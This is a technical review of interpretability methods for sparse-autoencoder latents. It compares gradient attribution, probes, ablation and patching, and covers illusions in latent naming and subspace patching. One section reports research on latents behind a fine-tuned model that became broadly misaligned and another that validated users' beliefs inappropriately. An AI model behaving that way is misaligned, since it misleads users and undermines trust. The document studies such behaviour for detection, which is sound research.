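Probes can also mislead in larger models. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used probes to find latents that predict wrong answers by two Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets. They removed latents that mainly tracked the prompt format, the answer letter or the topic, then kept those whose decoder directions pointed towards the right or the wrong answer's logit. Changing these latents at the question and answer-option tokens shifted the models' preferences more, and corrected more errors, than changing randomly chosen active latents. But it rarely changed an answer, and the direction of the effect was unstable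 when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. The final selection used the model's own answer logits, but it considered only each latent's direct contribution to them and left out the later layers' response.

A matched test on GPT-2 would take the gradient g of the logit difference itself with respect to the layer 7 activation and multiply it by the actual edit. The predicted effect is α(g · d) for steering and −z(g · d) for ablation. Xie and Al-Moubayed compare each edit with a run on the SAE's unedited reconstruction, so g should come from that run too. If the edit covers several tokens, the test should sum the predictions for those tokens, and any average should cover the same sentences as the measured effects. Apart from numerical error, the remaining mismatch would then come from the curvature of the later layers. Guo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-2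 with other tasks. Gradients through the model matched the sign of 92% of nonzero ablation effects, compared with 21% for a linear probe's predictions.

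## Cases where gradients predict interventions on latents well

Guo and colleagues ran this comparison on four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), with one public residual-stream SAE for each. In all four, the gradient of the model's own output predicted the effects of ablating a latent far better than a probe did.

Guo and colleagues selected latents using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. The prompts came from eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving an antonym, indirect object identification (IOI) and two-digit subtraction. The output was the log probability of the answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task. Their probe is a linear regression of this output on the component of the last token's activation along a latent's decoder direction. They fitted it only within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length,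 because otherwise most of its slope would have reflected differences between answers and prompt lengths.

### What activations alone leave open

Researchers often look for relevant latents by picking those whose activations rise and fall with a behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that such observational evidence, including correlations, rank tests and probe slopes, doesn't in general determine what an intervention will do.

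Their example of two latents that always have the same activation shows why:

H = (X, X) and F(x₁, x₂) = x₂

The probe predicts that raising the first latent by 1 has an effect of 1, but the true effect is 0. More prompts of the same kind can't correct the probe, because F = x₁, F = x₂ and F = (x₁ + x₂)/2 fit all of them equally well. The gradient of the actual function is (0, 1), which correctly predicts the effect of raising either latent.

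The general proof uses the same idea. We can learn from prompts how the output changes only along the differences between their activations. For an intervention in some other direction, we can change the function's slope along that direction without changing its output on any observed prompt. Suppose two prompts have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The function F = x₁ + t·x₂ fits both for every t, but steering along (0, 1) changes its output by t per unit. The two prompts are therefore compatible with any effect of steering along (0, 1), positive or negative.

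Nearly every steering direction in the experiment was of this kind. Each test group had at most 11 prompts, so the differences between them covered at most 10 directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For the median latent, more than 99.9% of the steering vector's length lay outside those directions. With enough varied prompts to cover the whole space, the tilting argument would no longer apply. But a finite sample would still leave the slopes uncertain, because separate points don't determine the curve between them. For example, the functions x and x + sin(πx) agree at every whole number, but there the first has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of 1 + π or 1 − π.

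The theorem concerns what could happen, so Guo and colleagues also measured the gap in the four models. They selected latents with FDFI, a statistical importance measure that allows for correlations between latents. For these latents, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's slope, depending on the model. Noise in the slopes doesn't explain this, because the median ratio was larger than observed in all 20,000 simulations where the true slope equalled the attribution. The evidence for wrong signs is weaker, since noise alone would have produced more sign disagreements than they observed. Among the 141 cases where the attribution and the slope both differed significantly from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

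### Why the probe and the gradient disagree

Guo and colleagues split the gap exactly into three terms:

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Here the attribution is the estimated effect of the edit itself, so for ablation its sign is the opposite of z(g · d).

The Stein residual comes from curvature, which can make a probe's slope across prompts differ from the average of the local slopes at each prompt. The omitted-variable term appears when another variable changes with the latent on ordinary text but not during the intervention, as in the example with two equal latents. The edit-gradient covariance appears when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. It is zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt, but can be large for ablation, which removes whatever activation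 the latent has.

The table shows one small example from the paper for each term. The last column gives the average effect of the edit, measured by rerunning the function.

| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Actual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stein residual, −2 | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable, 1 | Two equal values | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
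| Edit-gradient covariance, −0.5 | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe is exactly right and the gradient estimate is twice the actual effect, because the slope is 1 at x = 2 but falls to 0 on the way to x = 0. So the decomposition explains why the probe and the gradient differ, but one has to intervene to find out which is closer to the actual effect.

In the real models, curvature and omitted variables both mattered. For steering with the FDFI-selected latents, the median Stein residual was 58% to 92% as large as the probe's slope, and the median omitted-variable term was 41% to 59% as large. Under ablation, the covariance made up only 2% to 11% of the combined size of the terms.

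### Ablating one latent at a time

The most direct test on the real models sets one latent to zero at every token except the first, then compares the resulting change in the output with both predictions. The table gives the share of nonzero effects whose sign each prediction matched. The last column covers latents that had a non-negligible attribution but for which the probe predicted almost no change.

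| Model | Gradient | Probe | Latents with almost no predicted change from the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The gradient's average error was also smaller in every model, by 0.11 to 0.30 standard deviations of the answer's log probability. Guo and colleagues planned this test in advance, and it uses the intervention that z(g · d) is supposed to approximate, so the result is strong evidence that gradients can identify the direction of ablation effects.

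Random guesses would match about half of the signs. The probe matched only 17%, probably more because it predicted no change than because it predicted the wrong direction. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a miss, and the probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when someone ablates a latent that is active only at earlier tokens. In their breakdown, the probe and the gradient both predicted a non-negligible change for 331 combinations of latent and task, and the signs agreed in 217 of them (66%).

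Probes that average over several tokens remove most of this blindness but still overstate the effects in aggregate. When Guo and colleagues gave the probe the latent's scores at several tokens, the sign of its prediction for the last token reversed in 108 of 361 cases. The attribution stayed the same because it depends on the model and the edit, not on the choice of regression.

When Guo and colleagues ablated all the latents selected for a task together, the gradient also predicted the effect better than the probe in all four models. They had expected interactions between the latents to account for most of the gradient's remaining error in at least three models, but this was true only of Gemma-2-9B.

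### How far one can push a latent

Steering tests the same gradient over steps of different sizes. For each task, Guo and colleagues took the ten latents with the largest probe slopes and steered with each one at the last token. They first used steps of a quarter of the latent's usual standard deviation. At this step size, the gradient matched the sign of the effect in all 380 cases, and the median ratio of the measured effect to the gradient's estimate was between 1.000 and 1.001. The probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

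This near-perfect agreement mainly confirms that the gradients were calculated correctly. A gradient is the limit of such measurements as the steps shrink, and these steps changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%. The measurement also hides curvature, because Guo and colleagues steered in both directions and combined the results:

measured slope = (F(H + εd) − F(H − εd)) / 2ε

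Suppose F(z) = z + z² and the latent starts at z = 0, where the gradient is 1. Adding 1 to the latent raises the output by 2, and subtracting 1 leaves the output unchanged. The measured slope is (2 − 0)/2 = 1, which matches the gradient even though the gradient mispredicts the effect of both steps. The curvature term that Zhang and Wang calculate always cancels from this measurement, so the test can't detect the error that curvature causes in a single steering step.

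Larger steps are more informative. At ten standard deviations, the gradient still had the right sign in 379 of the 380 cases, and in 712 of 756 cases with FDFI-selected latents. Guo and colleagues then used steps of one and five times a latent's maximum activation on the test prompts. They counted the estimate as failing if the measured slope differed from it by more than half of the estimate. The table gives ranges across the four models.

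| Latents selected by | Step | Estimate fails | Most likely first answer token changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDFI | Maximum activation | 4–24% | 5–22% |
| FDFI | Five times the maximum | 65–74% | 30–68% |
| Probe slope | Maximum activation | 7–15% | 2–7% |
| Probe slope | Five times the maximum | 39–60% | 15–34% |

The gradient thus predicts the effect of an intervention fairly well for steps up to about a latent's maximum activation. At five times the maximum, it failed for most of the FDFI-selected latents in every model, though it was still closer to the actual effect than the probe's slope in at least 95% of cases. These larger steps also changed the model's answer most often, so a researcher who wants a strong steering effect may need a step too large for the gradient to predict its effect well.

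Ablation usually stays within the safer range because it moves a latent by its current activation, which can't exceed the maximum. This may help explain why gradients predicted the signs of ablation effects so well, and why Zhang and Wang found almost no error for SAE latents in GPT-2.

The evidence for this range is weaker than for the single-latent ablations. Guo and colleagues added the larger steps after seeing their main results, and they call all the steering comparisons descriptive because they set the step sizes using the test prompts. They also steered only at the last token. Steering at every token, or throughout a long answer, makes a larger total change, so gradient predictions could become unreliable at smaller step sizes.

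### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Guo and colleagues checked how often each method's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest steering effect at a step of one maximum activation. It was for the gradient in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, for the FDFI score in 3 and for the probe's slope in 1.

Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten latents per task and ablated each set on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, the sets with the largest gradient attributions had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. FDFI was more competitive than those methods and did better than gradient attribution on average in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison uses absolute effects, so it shows that gradient attributions identified influential latents but doesn't test whether they predicted the direction of the influence. Guo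 and colleagues designed both comparisons after seeing their main results.

For example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results, even though ablating the top-ranked latent changed the activation four times as much as ablating the 23rd. This was the only case that met the paper's selection rule, which required a result in the gradient's favour, so it is not evidence of how common such results are.

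In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar ranking on question answering. They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an SAE with 131,000 latents at layer 9, and questions that the model answered correctly. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies each latent's activation by its gradient, averages over the tokens and keeps the latents with positive scores. They compared it with ranking latents by average activation alone. The table shows how many answers were still exactly right after they zeroed the highest-ranked latents at every token.

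| Latents zeroed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by GradSAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The difference was larger in later layers. At layer 20, zeroing half as many latents as are typically active left 73.8% of answers correct when the latents were ranked by activation and 9.1% when they were ranked by GradSAE. GradSAE had a similar but smaller advantage on an SAE for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

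The activation ranking seems to do worse because it mostly reflects the passage rather than the question. Different questions about the same passage shared 90% of their top latents under the activation ranking, compared with 50% under GradSAE. To test this difference, Shu and colleagues removed the top latents for one question and inserted those for another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer in at most 8.0% of cases with GradSAE and 4.6% with the activation ranking. So GradSAE was better at finding the latents an answer depends on than those that would produce a different answer.

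These tests measure the ranking, not the individual estimates. The mathematical justification for the estimates also has a gap. Shu and colleagues expand the output around the state where the latent is zero, so the formula needs the gradient at that state, which would take a separate run for each latent. GradSAE instead uses the gradient with the latent still active. In the sigmoid example, those two gradients differ by a factor of about a hundred.

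Image models provide another favourable case. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text by converting both to vectors, called embeddings, and taking the cosine of the angle between them. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) trained SAEs on the output of CLIP's last transformer block. Only normalization, a linear projection and the cosine follow that block, so few operations can distort the estimate. The paper compared activation times gradient with Logit Lens, which scores a latent by how closely its direction matches the text.

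The cosine makes latents interact. Leaving out the normalization and projection for simplicity, suppose the text embedding is (1, 0), one latent contributes (4, 0) to the image embedding, and another contributes (0, 3). The image embedding is then (4, 3), and the match is 0.8. Removing the first latent would lower the match to 0, while removing the second would raise it to 1.

| Latent | True contribution | Activation × gradient | Logit Lens |
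| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Second | −0.20 | −0.29 | 0 |

Logit Lens doesn't show that the second latent makes the picture match the text less well. The gradient gives the correct signs and order for both latents but greatly understates the first latent's contribution. This happens because scaling an embedding doesn't change its cosine similarity to the text, so the gradient scores of all the latents, the SAE's bias and its error always add up to zero, however good the match is.

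Dreyer and colleagues removed the ten highest-scoring latents one at a time, using 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes. In another test, they started with no active latents and restored them in order of score. For the CLIP model in their main experiment, activation times gradient gave the largest drop in the match and the fastest recovery. Integrated gradients generally did better after many latents had been removed, but took about ten times the computation. When they averaged scores over random pictures instead of pictures of the relevant class, every method that depended on those pictures got much worse, and Logit Lens did best. An average attribution can therefore predict interventions poorly if it was computed on pictures that differ from the ones under study.

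Dreyer and colleagues tested attributions in a skin cancer classifier by changing the pictures. Two of the most influential latents responded to red or pink backgrounds, which the classifier treated as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers added red to the pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Both changes are in the direction the attributions suggested. Changing a picture's colour can affect many latents, so this test doesn't measure either latent's separate effect, but it shows that the attributions led the researchers to a real weakness. They then trained another classifier with random amounts of the red latent's direction added to the embeddings. Adding red to the pictures lowered that classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 percentage points.

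The common reason for using gradients in these studies is that a latent's activation may be a poor guide to its effect. Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which activations and effects rarely agreed, including *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025).

### Latents behind misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used attribution to search for latents that cause unwanted behaviour. An earlier OpenAI method picked the latents whose activations differed most between a model and a differently trained version of it, whereas attribution needs only one model. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and calculated every latent's attribution for each answer. They then ranked the latents by the average difference in attribution within pairs. Subtracting removes much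 of what the two answers share, such as their topic, and averaging reduces noise, but not errors that recur in every pair.

They tried this on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The second sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences and the 100 with the largest activation differences. They then sampled new answers while subtracting each latent's direction in the misaligned model or adding it in a separate aligned model. GPT-5 graded the answers to the first model's prompts.

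In both cases, more of the latents selected by attribution than by activation difference shifted the behaviour, and their average shift was larger. This supports using attribution to choose latents for steering. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the gradient, because the activation ranking compares two models, while the attribution ranking compares two answers from one model. Ranking latents by the difference in activation between the paired answers would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of the comparison.

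The same latent came first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it also increased both behaviours more than steering with any other tested latent, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words it promotes most include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, but steering with it produces aggressive and often violent rhetoric. Someone who looked only at the texts might have labelled it "politics" and ignored it.

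But these rankings can include inactive latents, because the formula scores the projection of the whole activation and doesn't use the encoder. Suppose latent A has direction (1, 0) and latent B has direction (0.8, 0.6). Only B is active, with a value of 5, so the activation is (4, 3). The average activation is zero, and the gradient of the loss is (−0.5, 0).

| | Latent A | Latent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
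| Activation in the SAE | 0 | 5 |
| Projection of the whole activation | 4 | 5 |
| Slope of the loss along the direction | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Score from the projection | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score from the SAE activation | 0 | 2.0 |

Both latents get the same score, although zeroing latent A would change nothing. The projection score is instead a correct first-order estimate of the effect of removing everything along A's direction, including B's contribution.

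Steering wouldn't reveal the problem, because adding A's direction lowers the loss by 0.5 per unit, more than adding B's, so A would look more important. Steering an aligned model can therefore show that a latent can cause a behaviour, but not that it caused the behaviour in the original answers. Subtracting the latent's direction in the misaligned model is a better test of whether it did, but this can also push the activation below its normal level, and in the example subtracting A's direction would still raise the loss.

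Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using attribution to find what caused an answer. One could test this on the original answers by replacing each selected latent's projection with its average and measuring the change in loss. For 100 latents and the 70 answers in the first case, this would take only 7,000 forward passes.

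## How a wrong attribution becomes a convincing explanation

To turn a list of attributions into an explanation, researchers rank the latents active on a prompt by attribution, name each one from the texts that activate it most, and read the names together as the reason for the output. The explanation seems right if the names suit the prompt, but they often would even if the attributions were wrong.

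Only active latents get a nonzero score. A latent that is active on a sentence about France is probably active on other texts about France, and its name comes from those texts, so the highest-ranked latents tend to have names that fit the input.

Suppose 16 latents are active on "The capital of France is", and 12 of them have names that fit the prompt, such as "France", "capital cities" or "geography". If someone picked three of the 16 at random, all three names would fit 39% of the time, and at least two would fit 86% of the time. A random ranking would therefore usually give a plausible account of why the model answered "Paris".

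Only parts of this argument have experimental support. Comparisons with ablation and patching show that scores can be wrong, and other studies have tested the naming step, but none measured how often people accept an explanation built on wrong scores. A latent's name is weak evidence for an explanation even when it fits the prompt, though a poor fit is a useful warning. David noticed a problem with his GPT-2 circuits because a latent for casual exclamations ranked near the top for two unrelated prompts.

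### Names that change with the texts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether a neuron keeps its apparent meaning when the texts change. They ran BERT, an older language model that turns a sentence into vectors, on 624,712 sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron.

Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, it responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who used only one dataset would have found consistent examples and given the neuron a misleading name.

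Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the sentences had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

Random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The samples were small, with 25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions, but the gap between these sets and random sentences is large.

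Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources: each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, nearby sentences tend to be similar, and annotators make mistakes. The top sentences along almost any direction may therefore come from one small neighbourhood and share a topic. Unlike these neurons, SAE latents are inactive on most text, so their names may be more stable, but the experiment doesn't test that.

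A partial remedy is to name units based on text from mixed sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its prompts from The Pile, a varied text collection, and the top prompts for its neurons came from at least two of the collection's parts. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

### Interpretable latents in untrained models

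A latent can also have an accurate name in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. They randomized the weights in several ways. One kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, and another used the weights from before training.

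A large language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activate the latent. Its scores for trained and random transformers were similar when the transformers were larger, but differed more for small ones such as Pythia-70M. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with a new random vector every time the token appeared. Scores fell to about chance, so the test can detect meaningless latents.

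The names given to latents in the random models may well have been correct. These latents tended to respond to one token or a few, and a random network can preserve differences between words that already exist in its input. In the trained model, but not in the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and the interpretability scores did not reflect this difference.

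A latent that responds to "France" can therefore get a fitting name and a high score even in a model that can't complete a sentence about France. The name describes what activates the latent but doesn't show that training gave it a role in producing the answer. Adebayo and colleagues found much the same with images, where a saliency map could outline an object without depending on what the classifier had learned.

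### Averages that fit no single prompt

Even if the names are right, averaging over a dataset can make a circuit look better than it is. The faithfulness formula of Marks and colleagues averages the model's output over prompts before comparing the circuit with the full model, so errors on different prompts can cancel.

Suppose half the prompts in an IOI test mention the correct name first and half mention it second. The output is the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one.

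| What remains intact | Correct name first | Correct name second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Circuit only | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing (everything at its average) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit's faithfulness is (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1, a perfect score. Computed separately for the two name orders, it is 2 and 0, so the circuit overshoots the full model's result on half of the prompts and favors neither name on the other half. An explanation of how the model finds the right name, if based on this circuit, would rest largely on the order of the names.

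Steering can mislead in the same way. The average output may rise smoothly with step size while the outputs for many individual prompts fall. A researcher who plots only the average would conclude that the latent promotes a behaviour, though it suppresses that behaviour on many prompts.

Any importance score, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, can have this problem when someone averages it over a chosen dataset. Showing the spread beside the average helps, and so does splitting the results by a factor that might matter, such as name order. But researchers have to choose that factor in advance, because if they try enough splits, they will eventually find one that seems to explain the variation. Removing prompts until the spread is small is no better, because it fits the dataset to the conclusion. A large spread can have several causes, such as the latent doing different things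 on different prompts or the output being noisier on some of them.

### An intervention that opens an unused pathway

An intervention is the usual check on an explanation, but it can produce the expected output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

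y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input changes h₁, but h₁ does not affect the output. The output depends on h₂, but h₂ is always zero. Only h₃ transmits the input's effect to the output. The table shows the result of patching values from the run for x = 5 into the run for x = 1.

| What the patch copies | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
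| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch copies the activation's component along a direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch adds half of that difference to h₂, which changes the output. The result is the same as for h₃, so this direction appears to carry the input too.

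The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units, and the gradient of the output is (0, 2, 1), so the estimated effect is 4, which is exactly the patch's actual effect. This match doesn't rule out a wrong explanation, because an attribution can agree perfectly with its intervention while both lead readers to infer a pathway that the network never used.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, both in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer.

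The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues removed that disconnected part from the learned direction and patched again. The residual stream has no such part, so there they removed the part that isn't read by three attention heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that the preference disappears on average.

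| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a disconnected part of the direction, which can't affect the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect passes both checks, and a gradient also worked well. The direction that most changes the three heads' choice between the names reduced the preference by 112%, and by 106% without its disconnected part.

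Makelov and colleagues trained the MLP direction on one set of sentences and tested it on others with different names, objects, places and templates, but this did not expose the problem. They exposed it by replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger, so the result doesn't depend on anything that this MLP learned.

They acknowledge that the MLP may instead contain two real signals about name order that cancel out. They consider this less likely, partly because their argument predicts such directions in every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all of those layers took part. They also concede that a different choice of axes in the small network would make the misleading direction look like the real one. Their claim relies on treating attention heads and MLP layers as meaningful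 units.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a good explanation need not avoid those directions.

They support this by applying the removal test to h₃, the unit that carries the input in the small network. Part of h₃'s direction counts as disconnected under the test, because one mix of h₂ and h₃ leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

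But the calculation uses a vector of length less than one, and the formula for patching along a direction requires length one. Rescaling the vector brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues do rescale and expect this to make the problem worse, when rescaling actually removes the problem. The small network still doesn't show that the test works, because its output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both h₃ and the misleading direction reduce to it once the disconnected part is removed. With rescaling, the test therefore accepts both. The MLP in GPT-2 writes to 768 dimensions, so there the test can distinguish one direction from another.

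Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name can be large when the probabilities barely change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

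Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion when changing the facts a model recalls, such as making GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, their direction in the residual stream changed the answer in 70% of cases, while their direction in the MLP changed it in 4%. Both groups conclude that the MLP contributes little to the model's use of name order. They disagree about whether a partial effect found by training a direction was ever a reason to think the MLP contributed more.

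### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect (141%) than the whole activation that contains it (124%). *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how this can happen. If two runs differ by Δ and g is the gradient of the output, patching along a direction d of length one has an approximate effect of

(g · d)(d · Δ)

This is the attribution patching estimate for that part of the activation, except that the paper takes the gradient halfway along the patch. To first order, the effects of orthogonal directions add up to the effect of the whole patch, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has a combined effect in the opposite direction.

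Suppose Δ = (1, 0). The table compares the whole patch with a direction halfway between Δ and the gradient.

| Gradient | Whole patch | Halfway direction | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.207 | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the change between the runs has no effect on the output, but patching along the halfway direction does. This is the subspace illusion again. In the first row, the same mechanism exaggerates a real effect.

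A training objective that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. In experiments with fourteen models, patching a direction learned by standard DAS just before the output had a larger effect than patching the whole activation on almost all tasks. On film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect was three times as large. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the direction isolates the concept.

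SAE training doesn't normally reward effects on the output, so this result doesn't carry over directly. But a latent's score is also a change multiplied by a slope, so picking the largest of many thousands of scores may partly select for the same excess. Patching the whole activation takes one extra run per pair of prompts. If a single latent has a larger effect than that patch, and nonlinear effects don't account for the difference, then the other latents or the reconstruction error must be offsetting it, and the explanation should include them.

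### Causes that ablation misses

An intervention can also show no effect for a latent that matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would not reveal either as a cause.

Attention self-repair hides the effects of tokens in this way, and two latents that saturate the same later component can hide each other's effects too. The attribution and the single ablation then both indicate that neither latent matters, so an explanation based on them would omit both causes.

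In a related case, one component normally performs a function, and a backup performs it only when that component is missing. Researchers have found such backups among attention heads. Suppose the main component contributes 1, and ablating it makes a backup contribute 0.7.

| Ablated | Output | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | |
| Main component | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

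Mueller says that single ablations would find the main component and miss the backup. That is true here, but if the backup contributed the full 1, ablating the main component would leave the output unchanged, and single ablations would miss both. The gradient with respect to the main component, taken while the backup is inactive, gives an estimate of 1. This matches what the component contributed in the original run, but not the effect of ablating it. A mismatch between a gradient and an ablation therefore doesn't by itself show which better explains the original output.

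Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a case in a large language model where two components each produce the same behaviour in full, so that ablating either one alone changes nothing. When several components do similar work, their effects usually add up, so each one still has a measurable share. There is better evidence for backup components, which take over when another component is ablated. Mueller recommends ablating combinations of components, and activating normally inactive ones to see whether they can produce the behaviour.

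A chain of causal links can mislead even if each link is correct. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Likewise, if latent A activates latent B, and B raises the output, A may still have no overall effect because it also lowers the output by another path. A chain of strong edges in an attribution graph is therefore no substitute for testing whether the first node affects the last.

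Dropping latents with little direct effect on the output can hide how the model computes the latents that remain. Marks and colleagues found a latent in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit had no edges leading to it. Mueller applied their method again with that latent's activation as the output. The new circuit showed that latents for particular numbers fed latents for number sequences, which in turn fed latents for increasing sequences.

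### Controls that can tell the difference

No single control catches all of these errors. The table lists the main ones and the cases that used them.

| Control | Error it can reveal | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions or latents | A name or effect that almost any unit would have | Bolukbasi and colleagues for names; Nourbakhsh and colleagues for effects |
| Texts from several sources | A name that fits only one dataset | Bolukbasi and colleagues; *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* |
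| Held-out prompts | A result that fits only the prompts used to find it | Makelov and colleagues on IOI; Guo and colleagues |
| Randomized model | A result that doesn't depend on training | Heap and colleagues; Makelov and colleagues; Adebayo and colleagues for images |
| Patching the whole activation | An effect that exists only for an isolated part | Makelov and colleagues; *Whose Effect Is It?* |
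| Ablating several latents together | Causes that replace one another | Guo and colleagues; recommended by Mueller |

The intervention should also match the claim. To show that a latent contributed to an answer, researchers have to remove its actual activation on that prompt. Steering with a large multiple of its direction shows only that the latent can produce the behaviour. OpenAI's steering check in an aligned model has this limit. Guo and colleagues tested both ordinary ablations and larger steering steps.

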